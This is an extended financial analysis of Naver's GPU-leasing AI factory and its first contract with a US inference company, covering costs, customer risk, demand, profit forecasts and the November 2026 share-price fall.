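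Electricity costs more in South Korea than in the US, but the difference is too small to decide where the computing is located. In October 2024 the state utility KEPCO raised its average rate for large industrial users to about 183 won (13 to 14 cents) per kilowatt-hour, while US industrial users paid about 8 cents on average that year. At those rates, running 20 MW around the clock would cost roughly $10 million a year more in South Korea, or perhaps $12 million with cooling. That is 3 or 4 percent of what the customer pays each year, so a cheaper building or an earlier start could easily make up for it.

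Getting the electricity may be harder than paying for it. A law that took effect in June 2024 introduced a grid assessment for new users of 10 MW or more, to move large loads away from the crowded Seoul area. Ryu told a conference in October that power was already difficult to obtain and could become a bottleneck for the industry, and asked the government for help with supply and permits. President Lee Jae Myung has since promised to use all the government's capabilities to support AI.

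Naver avoids much of this problem for the first 200 MW by using Sejong's existing grid connection and renting buildings that already have power. Choi plans to reach 1 GW by building on new sites, where Naver would have to secure the grid connection and permits itself.

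## Evidence on the customer and on demand for rented computing

Even if Naver opens its machines on time, it gets paid only if the US inference company sells enough tokens to afford the rent. That company is still unnamed, but other US inference companies published figures on their sales, funding and computing during 2026, which give a fair idea of the kind of customer Naver has.

### How an inference company covers its rent

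An inference company pays for its GPUs by the hour. It can charge its clients by the token or for a GPU kept ready for them (Sean, 2026, *Who Sells AI Inference, Explained*). A client that reserves a GPU pays for its idle time, but the inference company bears that cost when it charges by the token.

Much of this business is running open models, which anyone can download and adapt for free. The models don't come with computing power, so the inference company supplies the GPUs and the software, according to Mint's *The $13 Billion AI Startup Betting on Cheaper Alternatives to OpenAI, Anthropic*.

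Fireworks, one of the largest of these companies, had annualized revenue of about $1 billion in July and processed about 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SVDaily's *Fireworks Explodes With $1.5 Billion Round* (2026). That is about 7 cents of revenue per million tokens. At that rate, a GPU that costs $4 an hour, near the low end of the estimates for Naver's contract, would have to process about 58 million tokens an hour to cover its rent.

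Fireworks has not said how many tokens each of its GPUs handles. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in March 2025 that its service processed 776 billion tokens in a day on an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800s, or about 18 million tokens per GPU-hour. At Fireworks' average price, that would bring in only $1.20 per GPU-hour.

The B300 is much faster than the H800. If a fully loaded B300 handled five times as many tokens, or 90 million an hour, it would earn about $6.20 an hour and would have to be busy 65 percent of the time to cover its cost. If token prices fell by a quarter, it would have to be busy 87 percent of the time. If they fell by more than 35 percent, the company would lose money even with every GPU fully loaded.

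The estimate is rough. Fireworks also sells training, and its average price covers both the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, which usually cost more. Small models process far more tokens per hour than DeepSeek's large one, and those tokens sell for less. The inference company also has to pay its staff.

Income per token can rise as well as fall. Fireworks' revenue grew fivefold while its daily token volume nearly tripled, so it earned more per token than before. This may be partly because it sold more training or reserved more GPUs for single clients.

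An inference company can also choose which machines get the steadiest work. Baseten, a competitor of Fireworks, used 87 clusters at 18 cloud providers in June, according to Verdict's *Baseten secures $1.5bn in Series F funding for AI inference platform*. A company with that many suppliers could keep a long-term block like Naver's busy around the clock and rent extra GPUs elsewhere for the daily peak. The 65 percent would then be much easier to reach on Naver's machines than across the whole company.

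### Three companies of this type

Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI are useful examples because their 2026 figures are public. No reliable source links any of them to the contract.

Baseten raised $3 billion in early December. It said its annualized revenue had tripled since June but declined to give the amount, according to PYMNTS's *AI Inference Startup Baseten Raises $3 Billion* (2026). In May, Newcomer's *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status* gave a reported figure of $600 million, so annualized revenue may now be about $1.8 billion. Together AI discloses its bookings, the value of the contracts it signs, rather than its revenue. Its bookings passed $1.15 billion a year in the quarter before its July funding round, according to Verdict's *Open-source AI firm Together AI secures $800m in Series C*.

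| Company | Annual sales | Latest funding round | Naver's customer's yearly payment as a share of those sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Over $1 billion in revenue (July) | $1.5 billion, at a valuation of $17.5 billion | 30–38 percent |
| Baseten | Perhaps $1.8 billion in revenue (December) | $3 billion, at valuations of $26 billion and $30 billion | 17–21 percent |
| Together AI | Over $1.15 billion in bookings (July) | $800 million, at a valuation of $8.3 billion | 26–33 percent |

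The last column uses $300 million to $375 million a year, the contract's value spread over five or four years. A company of this size could plausibly pay that, but the payments would be a large part of its costs. A smaller company would be relying heavily on growth to pay it. Modal, which sells inference and computing for AI agents, had only just passed $300 million in annualized revenue in May.

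The contract is also large compared with other commitments by young AI companies. Together AI's deal for a cluster of B300s at IBM is worth $240 million, less than a sixth as much (Network World's *IBM, Together AI team to offer open-source AI inference in the cloud*). Cohere, a Canadian model developer, signed a five-year contract with the cloud company Boost Run worth $525.6 million, or about $105 million a year (Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal*).

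Nvidia has invested in Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI. It may therefore own a stake in Naver's customer too, which would make the project's financing somewhat more circular. The effect could be small, because Nvidia was one of 17 investors that Fireworks named in its July round.

### Can a young company keep paying until 2031?

Because of Naver's payment guarantee, the customer's failure could leave Naver paying for machines that earn nothing.

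If the customer resembles the companies in the table, it looks unlikely to fail in the first year or two. Fireworks' July round alone raised about as much as the whole Naver contract is worth, although Fireworks also has to pay for engineers and other computing. The later years are harder to judge, because by then the customer will have spent today's funding and will depend on its own sales or new investors.

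Some investors doubt that inference companies can earn good margins. They have to keep GPUs running in case requests arrive, and they compete with cloud companies and model developers that don't lease computing in the same way. Newcomer reports that their products are similar enough for clients to switch to whoever is cheapest. A client that pays by the token might leave within weeks, but the inference company would still owe several years of rent.

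Several inference companies may also depend on the same clients. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, is a customer of Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI. If it moved its work to its own machines or to a large model developer, all three would lose business at once. Baseten's chief executive, Tuhin Srivastava, said in 2025 that he expected his company's largest clients in five years to be firms that did not yet exist. He meant this optimistically, but if he is right, nobody can yet identify the clients Baseten will depend on most in 2030.

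The usual protections against this risk all have limits when the customer is young. A prepayment covers less of the risk as the customer deducts it from its bills. A deposit or bank guarantee normally lasts until the end of the contract, but the customer may have to set aside cash it would rather spend on growth. An independent start-up has no parent company to guarantee payment, and its investors aren't normally liable for its debts. Naver has announced none of these protections, though it may have obtained one.

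A deposit could cover much of Naver's loss if the customer stopped paying. Suppose that happens after two years and Naver rents the machines to somebody else at 60 percent of the original price. Over the rest of the term, Naver would lose $300 million on a four-year contract or $360 million on a five-year one, plus whatever it lost while the machines sat idle. A deposit of six months' payments would cover 63 percent of the $300 million or 42 percent of the $360 million.

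### Talks over the other 180 MW

Naver would be less exposed to this customer if it had others. iNews24 reported that Kim Hee-chul expected the talks with more than ten companies over the remaining 180 MW to produce further contracts, which Naver would announce one by one. 정 describes the potential customers as global AI companies from North America and other regions outside Asia.

Naver would need nine more contracts of 20 MW to fill the first phase. If it were talking to exactly ten companies that each wanted 20 MW, nine would have to sign. Large model developers, which Observer says are among the prospects, could take much more, so two or three contracts might be enough. Larger contracts would fill the first phase sooner but work against Choi's aim of relying less on any one client.

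The talks are weak evidence of demand because they don't commit anyone to a deal. A company looking for 20 MW will probably ask several providers for offers, and each provider can then count it as a prospect. Ten companies in talks with Naver could also be in talks with CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN.

In August, Choi expected to fill the first capacity with large global customers, companies in Nvidia's network, and Naver's own business and government clients (정). The first contract and the prospects described in November appear to come mainly from large global customers, perhaps with help from Nvidia. There is no sign yet of a large order from Naver's existing clients.

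### How scarce is computing?

Evidence of demand is more useful from buyers than from providers, which benefit when customers believe they have to hurry. Alphabet, Google's parent company, both buys and sells computing. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in July that demand was still growing faster than the company's investment, even after three years of rapid expansion. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that Alphabet planned to rent more computing from outside providers in the third quarter. It would have little reason to do so if it had spare machines.

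Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the same month that no company in the industry felt it had too much computing. He was defending Meta's own spending, so his statement is weaker evidence than Alphabet's plan to pay for more computing.

The most relevant evidence for Naver comes from companies like its customer. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported in November that start-ups which lease and resell computing were finding it harder to get enough. Some had begun to buy chips themselves, which requires capital they had so far avoided spending. This shortage could explain why a US company would rent machines in South Korea that won't be ready until 2027, and it is consistent with the rise in GPU rents during 2026.

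In August the research firm Gartner forecast that spending on rented AI computing would grow 96 percent in 2026, to $42 billion, and reach $66 billion in 2027. It expected inference to make up 55 percent of the total in 2026 and 59 percent in 2027, Network World reports. Spending on inference would therefore rise from about $23 billion to $39 billion in a year. Gartner attributes the growth mainly to the spread of AI agents, which call a model many times to complete one task.

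Naver would need only a small share of this market. At the first contract's price, the full 200 MW, which Naver does not plan to reach until 2028, would bring in $3 billion to $3.75 billion a year, or about 5 percent of Gartner's figure for 2027. But if spending rises by 57 percent while the supply of GPUs doubles, rents will probably fall even though the market is growing.

### Why the shortage might not last

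Korea JoongAng Daily wrote in October that fears of an AI bubble were growing just as Naver needed a steady stream of customers. A bubble would hurt Naver because investors fund both the inference companies and many of the young firms that buy tokens from them. If investors pulled back, the buyers would cut their use of AI, the inference companies would lose revenue, and neither could easily raise money to cover the gap. One skeptical investor told Newcomer that venture capital firms were valuing inference companies on revenue and assuming that margins didn't matter.

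High rents also attract new sellers. Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that outsiders were offering Meta very high prices for computing and that it might make sense to rent some out. His remark is evidence that computing was scarce in July 2026 and that new supply could end the shortage. Meta has been a major customer of neoclouds, so if it became a seller, they would face a new competitor as well as lower demand.

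Neoclouds are vulnerable to such a change because they depend on few buyers. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that Nebius, like CoreWeave, relies heavily on Microsoft, and that its other main customer is Meta. Microsoft and Meta also build their own data centers. If they needed less outside computing, CoreWeave and Nebius would have large blocks of capacity to rent out again as contracts ended, and would probably offer them to the inference companies and model developers that Naver is courting.

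The inference companies that are buying chips could also become a problem. They are buying them because computing is scarce, but once they own enough machines, they will have less reason to renew a lease in 2031.

Kim Jin-gu, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, agrees that agents will drive demand but expects lasting demand to concentrate around the leading model developers. He therefore wants more evidence that Naver can earn steady revenue by winning many separate customers with locally controlled AI, and he recommends closer ties with the leading developers (이).

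If he is right, Naver's first customer may belong to the weaker part of the market. Many inference companies depend on developers continuing to release open models, and on those models staying close enough to the best closed ones for clients to accept the difference. Mint reported that the most popular open models in June came from Chinese developers, so US inference companies have little control over either condition.

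The 2026 figures do not support his view so far. Baseten's revenue tripled in about six months, which would be very unlikely if clients were abandoning open models. Baseten also said in June that leading makers of AI applications were spending 30 to 50 percent of their model budgets on customized models, although it sells that service itself. If demand did move to the leading developers, Naver could still benefit because they also rent computing, but it would have to win bigger contracts from customers with more bargaining power.

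There is good evidence that computing was scarce in late 2026. That scarcity improves Naver's chances of selling the capacity due in 2027 and, to a lesser extent, the capacity due in 2028. It is a poor guide to rents in 2031, when Naver may have to find new users for the first customer's GPUs.

### A "sovereign AI" project with an American customer

Naver has often presented the project as "sovereign", or locally controlled, AI. In June, Naver Cloud's chief executive, Kim Yu-won, said the company would become a key supplier for Asia's fast-growing demand, Money Today reported. A Naver official told Kyunghyang Shinmun in July that it would be hard to compete directly with the big technology companies' capital. The official said Naver would instead look for customers who wanted to avoid depending on those companies, first in Asia, then in Europe and the Middle East.

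The first sale went to a company from the United States, where those competitors are strongest. The prospective customers for the remaining capacity are also from outside Asia, which is stronger evidence than the nationality of one buyer that the project is, so far, more like an ordinary export business than a supplier of national AI.

The contract with a US customer is consistent with Naver's earlier statements. Its July announcement called the project sovereign infrastructure but also promised computing to AI companies in both South Korea and the United States (Naver). A week before the contract, Kim Byung-jun said that Naver Cloud would use a leading position in Asia to expand worldwide (한).

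The contract also does not show that Korean demand is missing. Governments and large companies often take longer to buy than start-ups do, and the South Korean government already has Naver Cloud running some of its GPUs. If the US customer used the machines to serve Korean clients, those clients would get only part of what "sovereign" suggests, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that a US company controls even when the data is stored abroad.

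The first contract covers a tenth of the planned 200 MW, so most of the capacity is still open to Korean customers. If North American companies take the rest on similar terms, Korean companies and government agencies that want a large block of Naver's new machines may have to wait until it builds more.

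## Profit forecasts and the share price

Naver has given investors a profit forecast for the AI factory business as a whole, but not for the US contract. Outsiders can still roughly estimate the contract's profit, and the estimate depends mostly on how long the GPUs keep earning money.

### What Naver expects to earn

When Naver announced the project in June, it aimed for annual sales of 20 trillion won within five years and an operating margin above 20 percent, according to *NAVER Partners with NVIDIA to Enter the NeoCloud Market* (Kim, 2026). The operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs and depreciation, before interest and tax. In August, finance chief Kim Hee-chul said the margin would start low and pass 10 percent as the business matured, and that it could later reach 20 percent or more, Newspim's 정 reported.

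On the November call, Naver added dates to its forecast, saying it expects an operating profit from 2027 and a margin well above 10 percent from 2028, when the business is fully running. It blamed the low initial margin on the gap of about two months between the arrival of equipment and the start of service (정).

It is unclear which margin Naver means. In August the company said its wholly owned operating company would keep the margin, while Brookfield's vehicle would earn a separate return. That margin is calculated after the usage fee. The margin in Naver's consolidated accounts would probably be higher, because it also includes the money that goes to Brookfield and the banks.

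At a margin of 15 percent, the contract's 400 to 500 billion won of yearly revenue would produce 60 to 75 billion won of operating profit. Naver's operating profit in 2025 was 2.2 trillion won on sales of 12.04 trillion, so the contract would add about 3 percent. Selling the full 200 MW at the same price and margin would add 27 to 34 percent. The first contract therefore matters to shareholders mainly as an indication of what the remaining capacity might earn.

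### A profit account for the 20 MW

The account below covers one full year of service. It treats Naver and Asset Co. as one business, as the consolidated accounts will, and makes these assumptions:

- The equipment costs $1 billion, a tenth of the budget for 200 MW, and lasts five years.
- The site draws 20 MW all year and pays 183 won per kilowatt-hour, KEPCO's average rate for large industrial users after its 2024 increase.
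- Space costs $150 per kilowatt a month. This is a guess, because Naver has not published its rents.
- Staff, repairs, network connections and insurance cost $15 million a year, which is also a guess.

| $ million a year | If the whole contract runs five years | If it runs four years |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 300 | 375 |
| Electricity | 24 | 24 |
| Space | 36 | 36 |
| Staff, repairs and other costs | 15 | 15 |
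| Depreciation | 200 | 200 |
| Operating profit | 25 | 100 |
| Operating margin | 8 percent | 27 percent |

The real contract mixes the two terms. If half the capacity ran for each term, the margin would be about 17 percent, which fits Naver's forecast for 2028. The estimate may be too low, because the $10 billion budget covers data centers as well as chips and may already include some of the cost of the space. Without the separate charge for space, the margins would be 20 and 36 percent.

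Depreciation is by far the largest cost, so the price of the equipment matters more than the price of electricity. A 10 percent discount on the equipment would save $20 million a year and add 5 to 7 percentage points to the margin. Electricity would have to become more than 80 percent cheaper to save the same amount. Nam Hyo-ji, an analyst at SK Securities, told The Korea Times that a large server order could give Naver a chance to negotiate lower costs with Nvidia.

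The 2027 forecast looks achievable but tight. If the machines arrive on 1 May and start work on 1 July, on five-year terms, they would bring in $150 million by December. Space and staff for eight months and electricity for six would cost about $46 million, and six months of depreciation would cost $100 million. That leaves $4 million, a margin of 3 percent. If Naver had to count depreciation from the day of delivery, it would lose $29 million instead. Accounting rules normally start depreciation when equipment is ready for use, which helps Naver.

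Naver Cloud's own profit depends on the fee it pays Asset Co. If the fee for these machines added up to the maximum Naver has guaranteed, spread evenly over eight years, it would be about $175 million a year. Naver Cloud would then keep 17 percent of revenue on a five-year contract and 33 percent on a four-year one. These margins are higher than those in the table only because the fee spreads the machines' cost over eight years, three or four of which come after this customer's contract ends.

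### Does the first contract pay for the machines?

Depreciation spreads the cost of the equipment over several years, but Asset Co. has to pay for it near the beginning. Calculating the cash flows over the whole contract avoids the need to choose a useful life for the GPUs.

The customer pays $1.5 billion in total. Over five years, running costs come to $375 million, leaving $1.125 billion, which is $125 million more than the $1 billion cost of the equipment. Over four years, running costs come to $300 million, leaving $1.2 billion, which is $200 million more than the equipment cost.

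Interest could use up most or all of the surplus. Banks are lending 85 percent of the project's cost, or about $850 million for these machines. The interest rate is not public. At 6 percent, the rate IREN paid to finance the machines it bought for Microsoft, interest would come to $153 million if Asset Co. repaid the loan evenly over five years, or $128 million over four. The project would end the first contract $28 million short in the five-year case and $72 million ahead in the four-year case. At 9 percent, it would end $105 million short or $9 million ahead, respectively. Brookfield also expects a return on the other 15 percent.

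The contract roughly pays for the machines and their financing, and much of the project's profit has to come from renting the machines out again. If the $1 billion already includes the space, the project would come out about $150 million to $215 million ahead with interest at 6 percent. Even then, Brookfield and Naver would share a fairly modest sum for four or five years of risk.

### How long will the GPUs earn money?

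A different assumption about GPU life can turn the same contract from a loss into a good profit:

| Assumed life | Depreciation a year | Margin, five-year contract | Margin, four-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $333 million | −36 percent | −9 percent |
| 5 years | $200 million | 8 percent | 27 percent |
| 6 years | $167 million | 19 percent | 36 percent |

The three-year row is too pessimistic unless the customer can leave early. If the customer has to pay for the full term, the machines would earn a fixed income for at least four years. The table also applies the same depreciation period to all the equipment, although the cooling and electrical equipment should outlast the GPUs.

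Large buyers of GPUs disagree about how long servers last. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. Michael Burry estimates two to three years and argues that technology companies overstate their profits by using longer lives.

Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of a GPU's "life": how long it stays in use and how long it holds its value. Running the 20 MW costs $75 million a year, or about 90 cents per GPU-hour if all the machines are B300s. The owner would rather rent out an old B300 for $1.50 an hour than switch it off, so the machine could stay in use for eight years. But after running costs, it would earn only 60 cents an hour towards its purchase price, compared with at least $2.70 under the present contract. The full use of old GPUs is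 good evidence that the chips still work, but not that a six-year depreciation schedule values them correctly.

If Naver depreciated the machines over six years, they would still be on its books at $333 million when a four-year contract ended. If no new customer wanted them, Naver would have to write off that sum, which would cancel two and a half years of the profit it had reported.

KB Securities was less worried in July. Its analyst Lee Ji-eun expected Nvidia to backstop the GPUs' resale value, according to *Naver Allays Concerns Over AI Factory Funding* (Kim, 2026). Nothing announced since commits Nvidia to buying old GPUs or making up a fall in their price. Lee also argued that Naver would not directly bear depreciation because Asset Co. would own the chips. That was reasonable at the time, but Naver has since said it expects to consolidate Asset Co., which would put the depreciation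 in Naver's accounts.

### Kiwoom's model and the contract's price

Kim Jin-gu of Kiwoom Securities published the most transparent forecast. In his August report, he assumes that Naver has 1 GW in 2032, with 500,000 GPUs that customers use 75 percent of the time at $5 an hour. The calculation for sales is:

500,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × 75 percent × $5 = $16.4 billion

At his exchange rate of 1,425 won to the dollar, that is 23.4 trillion won. He assumes a 15 percent margin, which gives an operating profit of 3.5 trillion won.

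The contract's price fits Kiwoom's model well. Sales in the model come to 23.4 billion won ($16.4 million) per megawatt, and the US customer will pay 20 to 25 billion won ($15 million to $18.75 million) per megawatt a year.

The match is partly luck, because Kiwoom's assumptions differ from the contract in ways that offset each other. Kiwoom assumes 2 kilowatts per GPU, which is too little for Vera Rubin. At a more realistic 3.3 kilowatts, 1 GW would power about 300,000 GPUs, and the same formula would give only 14 trillion won. But Kiwoom's revenue per GPU is probably too low, because a Vera Rubin GPU should rent for more than the assumed $5 an hour, and a customer that reserves machines normally pays for all the hours, not the assumed 75 percent.

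Kiwoom is more pessimistic than Naver about the early years. It forecasts a margin of 2.5 percent in 2027, rising by 2.5 points a year. That puts the margin at 5 percent in 2028, when Naver expects well over 10. The account for the 20 MW supports Naver's figure if the GPUs last five years and the contract includes a fair share of four-year terms, but it supports a figure closer to Kiwoom's if nearly all the machines are on five-year terms.

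The model's 2027 sales figure of 2.3 trillion won is far too high as a forecast, because it is based on a full year of revenue from 100 MW, which Naver plans to reach only at the end of 2027. Kim's forecast of 14.5 trillion won for Naver's total 2027 sales excludes the AI factory, so he seems to use the model's early years mainly to build up to 2032.

He values the AI factory at 14.4 trillion won, or 30 percent of his valuation of Naver. He gets this figure by multiplying the after-tax profit for 2032 by ten and discounting the result by 10 percent a year. He chose the low multiple of ten because he has doubts about long-term demand. A margin of 10 percent instead of 15 would cut the AI factory's value by a third and his target price of 320,000 won a share by about 31,000 won.

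### Other forecasts, and the customers they assume

Meritz Securities expects a similar profit from much lower sales. In July, 김 reported that the firm forecast 14 trillion won of sales and 3.4 trillion won of operating profit for 2032, a margin of 24 percent. At the US customer's price, 14 trillion won of sales would require 560 to 700 MW of capacity. Meritz may therefore expect Naver to fall short of 1 GW or to charge lower prices. Its published headline figures are consistent with either.

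최 (2026) made the most optimistic forecast in *AI 팩토리, 보수적으로 추정해도 현재가치 19조*, a June report for DS Investment & Securities. Hana Securities forecast only as far as 2028 and expected a margin of 15 or 20 percent.

| Broker | Year | Capacity | Sales | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana, June | 2028 | 200 MW by year-end | 1.8 trillion won | 0.27 trillion won | 15 percent |
| DS, June | 2031 | 1,000 MW by year-end | 16.5 trillion won | 4.9 trillion won | 30 percent |
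| Meritz, July | 2032 | Not stated | 14 trillion won | 3.4 trillion won | 24 percent |
| Kiwoom, August | 2032 | 1,000 MW | 23.4 trillion won | 3.5 trillion won | 15 percent |

The US customer will pay 40 to 75 percent more per megawatt than the 14.2 billion won DS expected for 2027. Naver's target of 20 trillion won for 1 GW works out to 20 billion won per megawatt, the bottom of the contract's range. Hana thought that target looked somewhat high compared with CoreWeave's sales per megawatt.

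DS's profit forecast depends on low depreciation, however. For 2029 it expects earnings of 2.2 trillion won before depreciation and 0.75 trillion won after it. The difference of about 1.45 trillion won is a tenth of the $10 billion budget, which implies that the equipment lasts ten years. If it lasted five, depreciation would be 2.9 trillion won and the business would make an operating loss. DS may have put part of the equipment's cost under leases, which would reduce the discrepancy, and the US customer's higher price would make up some or all of it. But a 30 percent margin in 2031 looks hard to reach unless the GPUs last a long time.

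The brokers' assumptions about customers have proved the least accurate. DS estimated in June that Naver had secured customers for at least 400 MW. Korea Investment & Securities believed that Naver had found most of the customers for the first 200 MW, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver AI Factory Construction Is a Necessary Investment*. Five months later, Naver had announced one customer for 20 MW and was still negotiating over the other 180 MW, so the brokers may have counted customers who were still in talks as secured.

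Naver would need more customers to meet even the 2027 forecasts. Hana expected sales of 715 billion won that year and DS expected 850 billion, but the US contract would bring in only about 220 billion if all its machines started on 1 July. Kiwoom's and Meritz's forecasts for 2032 depend almost entirely on future customers, because a contract that starts in mid-2027 will end in 2031 or mid-2032 and contribute little or nothing to that year's sales.

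### The third-quarter results

Naver published its third-quarter results on the day it announced the contract. Sales rose 10.7 percent from a year earlier to 3.47 trillion won. Analysts had expected an operating profit of about 493 billion won, but Naver earned 451.3 billion, which was 20.9 percent less than a year earlier and about 8.5 percent short of the forecast. The operating margin fell from 18.2 to 13 percent. Profit had also missed forecasts in the second quarter, when Naver earned 520.3 billion won against a forecast of 566.2 billion, according to Eugene Investment & Securities.

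Marketing added more to Naver's costs than infrastructure did, although Korea JoongAng Daily, following Naver's own statement, attributed the fall to AI investment. Infrastructure costs rose 29.1 percent and marketing costs 32.3 percent, according to *네이버, 3분기 매출 3조4724억원⋯AI·콘텐츠 투자에 영업익 4513억원* (정, 2026). Applying those rates to the year-earlier figures in the DS report gives increases of about 64 billion won for infrastructure and 162 billion won for marketing, which includes shopping promotions and the rollout of payment terminals.

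The infrastructure increase is also weak evidence about the US contract, because it came from computing equipment for Naver's own use and newly opened server space. The machines for the AI factory had not yet started operating.

Kim Hee-chul told analysts that several costs, including sports broadcasting rights, had overlapped in the quarter, and that he expected margins to fall more slowly in the fourth quarter (iNews24). Ko Jun-hyuk of Shinhan Securities expected profitability to stay under pressure, which is compatible with Kim's forecast because margins can still be poor even if they fall more slowly.

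The size of the fall in operating profit helps to explain why the contract did not cheer investors up. Profit for a single quarter was 119 billion won lower than a year earlier. Even at a 20 percent margin, the contract would earn only 80 to 100 billion won in a full year, and not before 2027.

### The shares fell 11 percent in two days

Naver's shares closed at 194,300 won on 11 November, the day before the announcement. They fell 6.43 percent to 181,800 won on 12 November and another 5.12 percent to 172,500 won the next day, 이 reported. On 16 November they rose 0.23 percent.

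Brokers also lowered their target prices, the prices they expect a share to reach within about six to twelve months. iNews24 counted 10 cuts among the 18 brokers that published reports on Naver from 12 to 18 November. Samsung Securities went lowest, to 230,000 won. The Korea Times listed five others:

| Broker | Old target | New target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 400,000 won | 340,000 won | −15 percent |
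| Korea Investment | 360,000 won | 300,000 won | −17 percent |
| Shinhan | 310,000 won | 280,000 won | −10 percent |
| Meritz | 330,000 won | 270,000 won | −18 percent |
| SK | 320,000 won | 260,000 won | −19 percent |

All of these targets were still at least a third above the share price, but that is weak evidence that the shares were cheap, because South Korean brokers rarely advise selling. Changes in a target are more informative than its level. Kiwoom rated 96 percent of the companies it covered a buy in the year to June 2026, and DS rated more than 99 percent a buy at the end of March.

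November's cuts were also part of a much wider trend. Brokers issued 1,176 reports lowering target prices for South Korean companies that month and only 226 raising them, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo, which cited high interest rates and doubts about AI profits. The KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, was 22 percent lower on 1 December than on 13 August.

### Why the fall is not a verdict on the contract

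Investors learned about the contract and the disappointing profit on the same day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had driven the partnership with Naver, resigned at about the same time, raising doubts about future investment and technical cooperation. Nobody can tell from the two closing prices how much each piece of news affected the shares.

The contract probably wasn't the main cause of the fall, which was too large. Naver lost more than 3 trillion won of market value in two days, while the contract is worth 2 trillion won of revenue and perhaps 300 billion won of operating profit. Even if investors had decided it was worthless, that would explain less than a tenth of the fall. They might have taken its terms as a bad sign for the other 180 MW, but the price was ordinary for a long contract and brokers mostly complained about other things.

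Those complaints were mainly about the existing business. Samsung's Oh Dong-hwan did not expect the platform division's profitability to recover easily even in 2027. Lee Hyo-jin of Meritz thought damage to existing profits was more certain than success in the new business. She added that investors who want to own a neocloud have alternatives to Naver.

Investors may already have priced in some of the good news. Naver closed at 175,400 won on the first trading day of November and rose 11 percent before the announcement, so the two-day fall returned it to roughly where it had started the month. Analysts had also expected a customer. On 28 October, Hana's Lee Jun-ho predicted customer contracts within six months. Because the contract was expected and covered a tenth of the first phase, it gave investors little reason to buy at a higher price.

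The shares had risen on earlier news about the project when it was not accompanied by bad results. They rose as much as 13 percent during trading on 27 July, after Nvidia agreed to invest, and were up 5.85 percent on the morning of 28 October, after the Brookfield agreement. These gains weaken the case that investors simply dislike the AI factory, although both announcements were about funding and did not show whether customers would pay.

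From the start of November to 18 November, foreign investors bought about 154 billion won more of Naver's shares than they sold, the most for any South Korean company, iNews24 reported. Individual investors sold a net 194 billion won. The figures don't show why either group traded, and foreign funds may simply have bought because the price was lower.

Choi Seung-ho of Hyundai Motor Securities, apparently the same analyst who wrote the optimistic DS report in June, still thought AI infrastructure could turn Naver's fortunes around. But he now advised investors to wait until the second quarter of 2027 to buy, and to see first how many orders the company had received.
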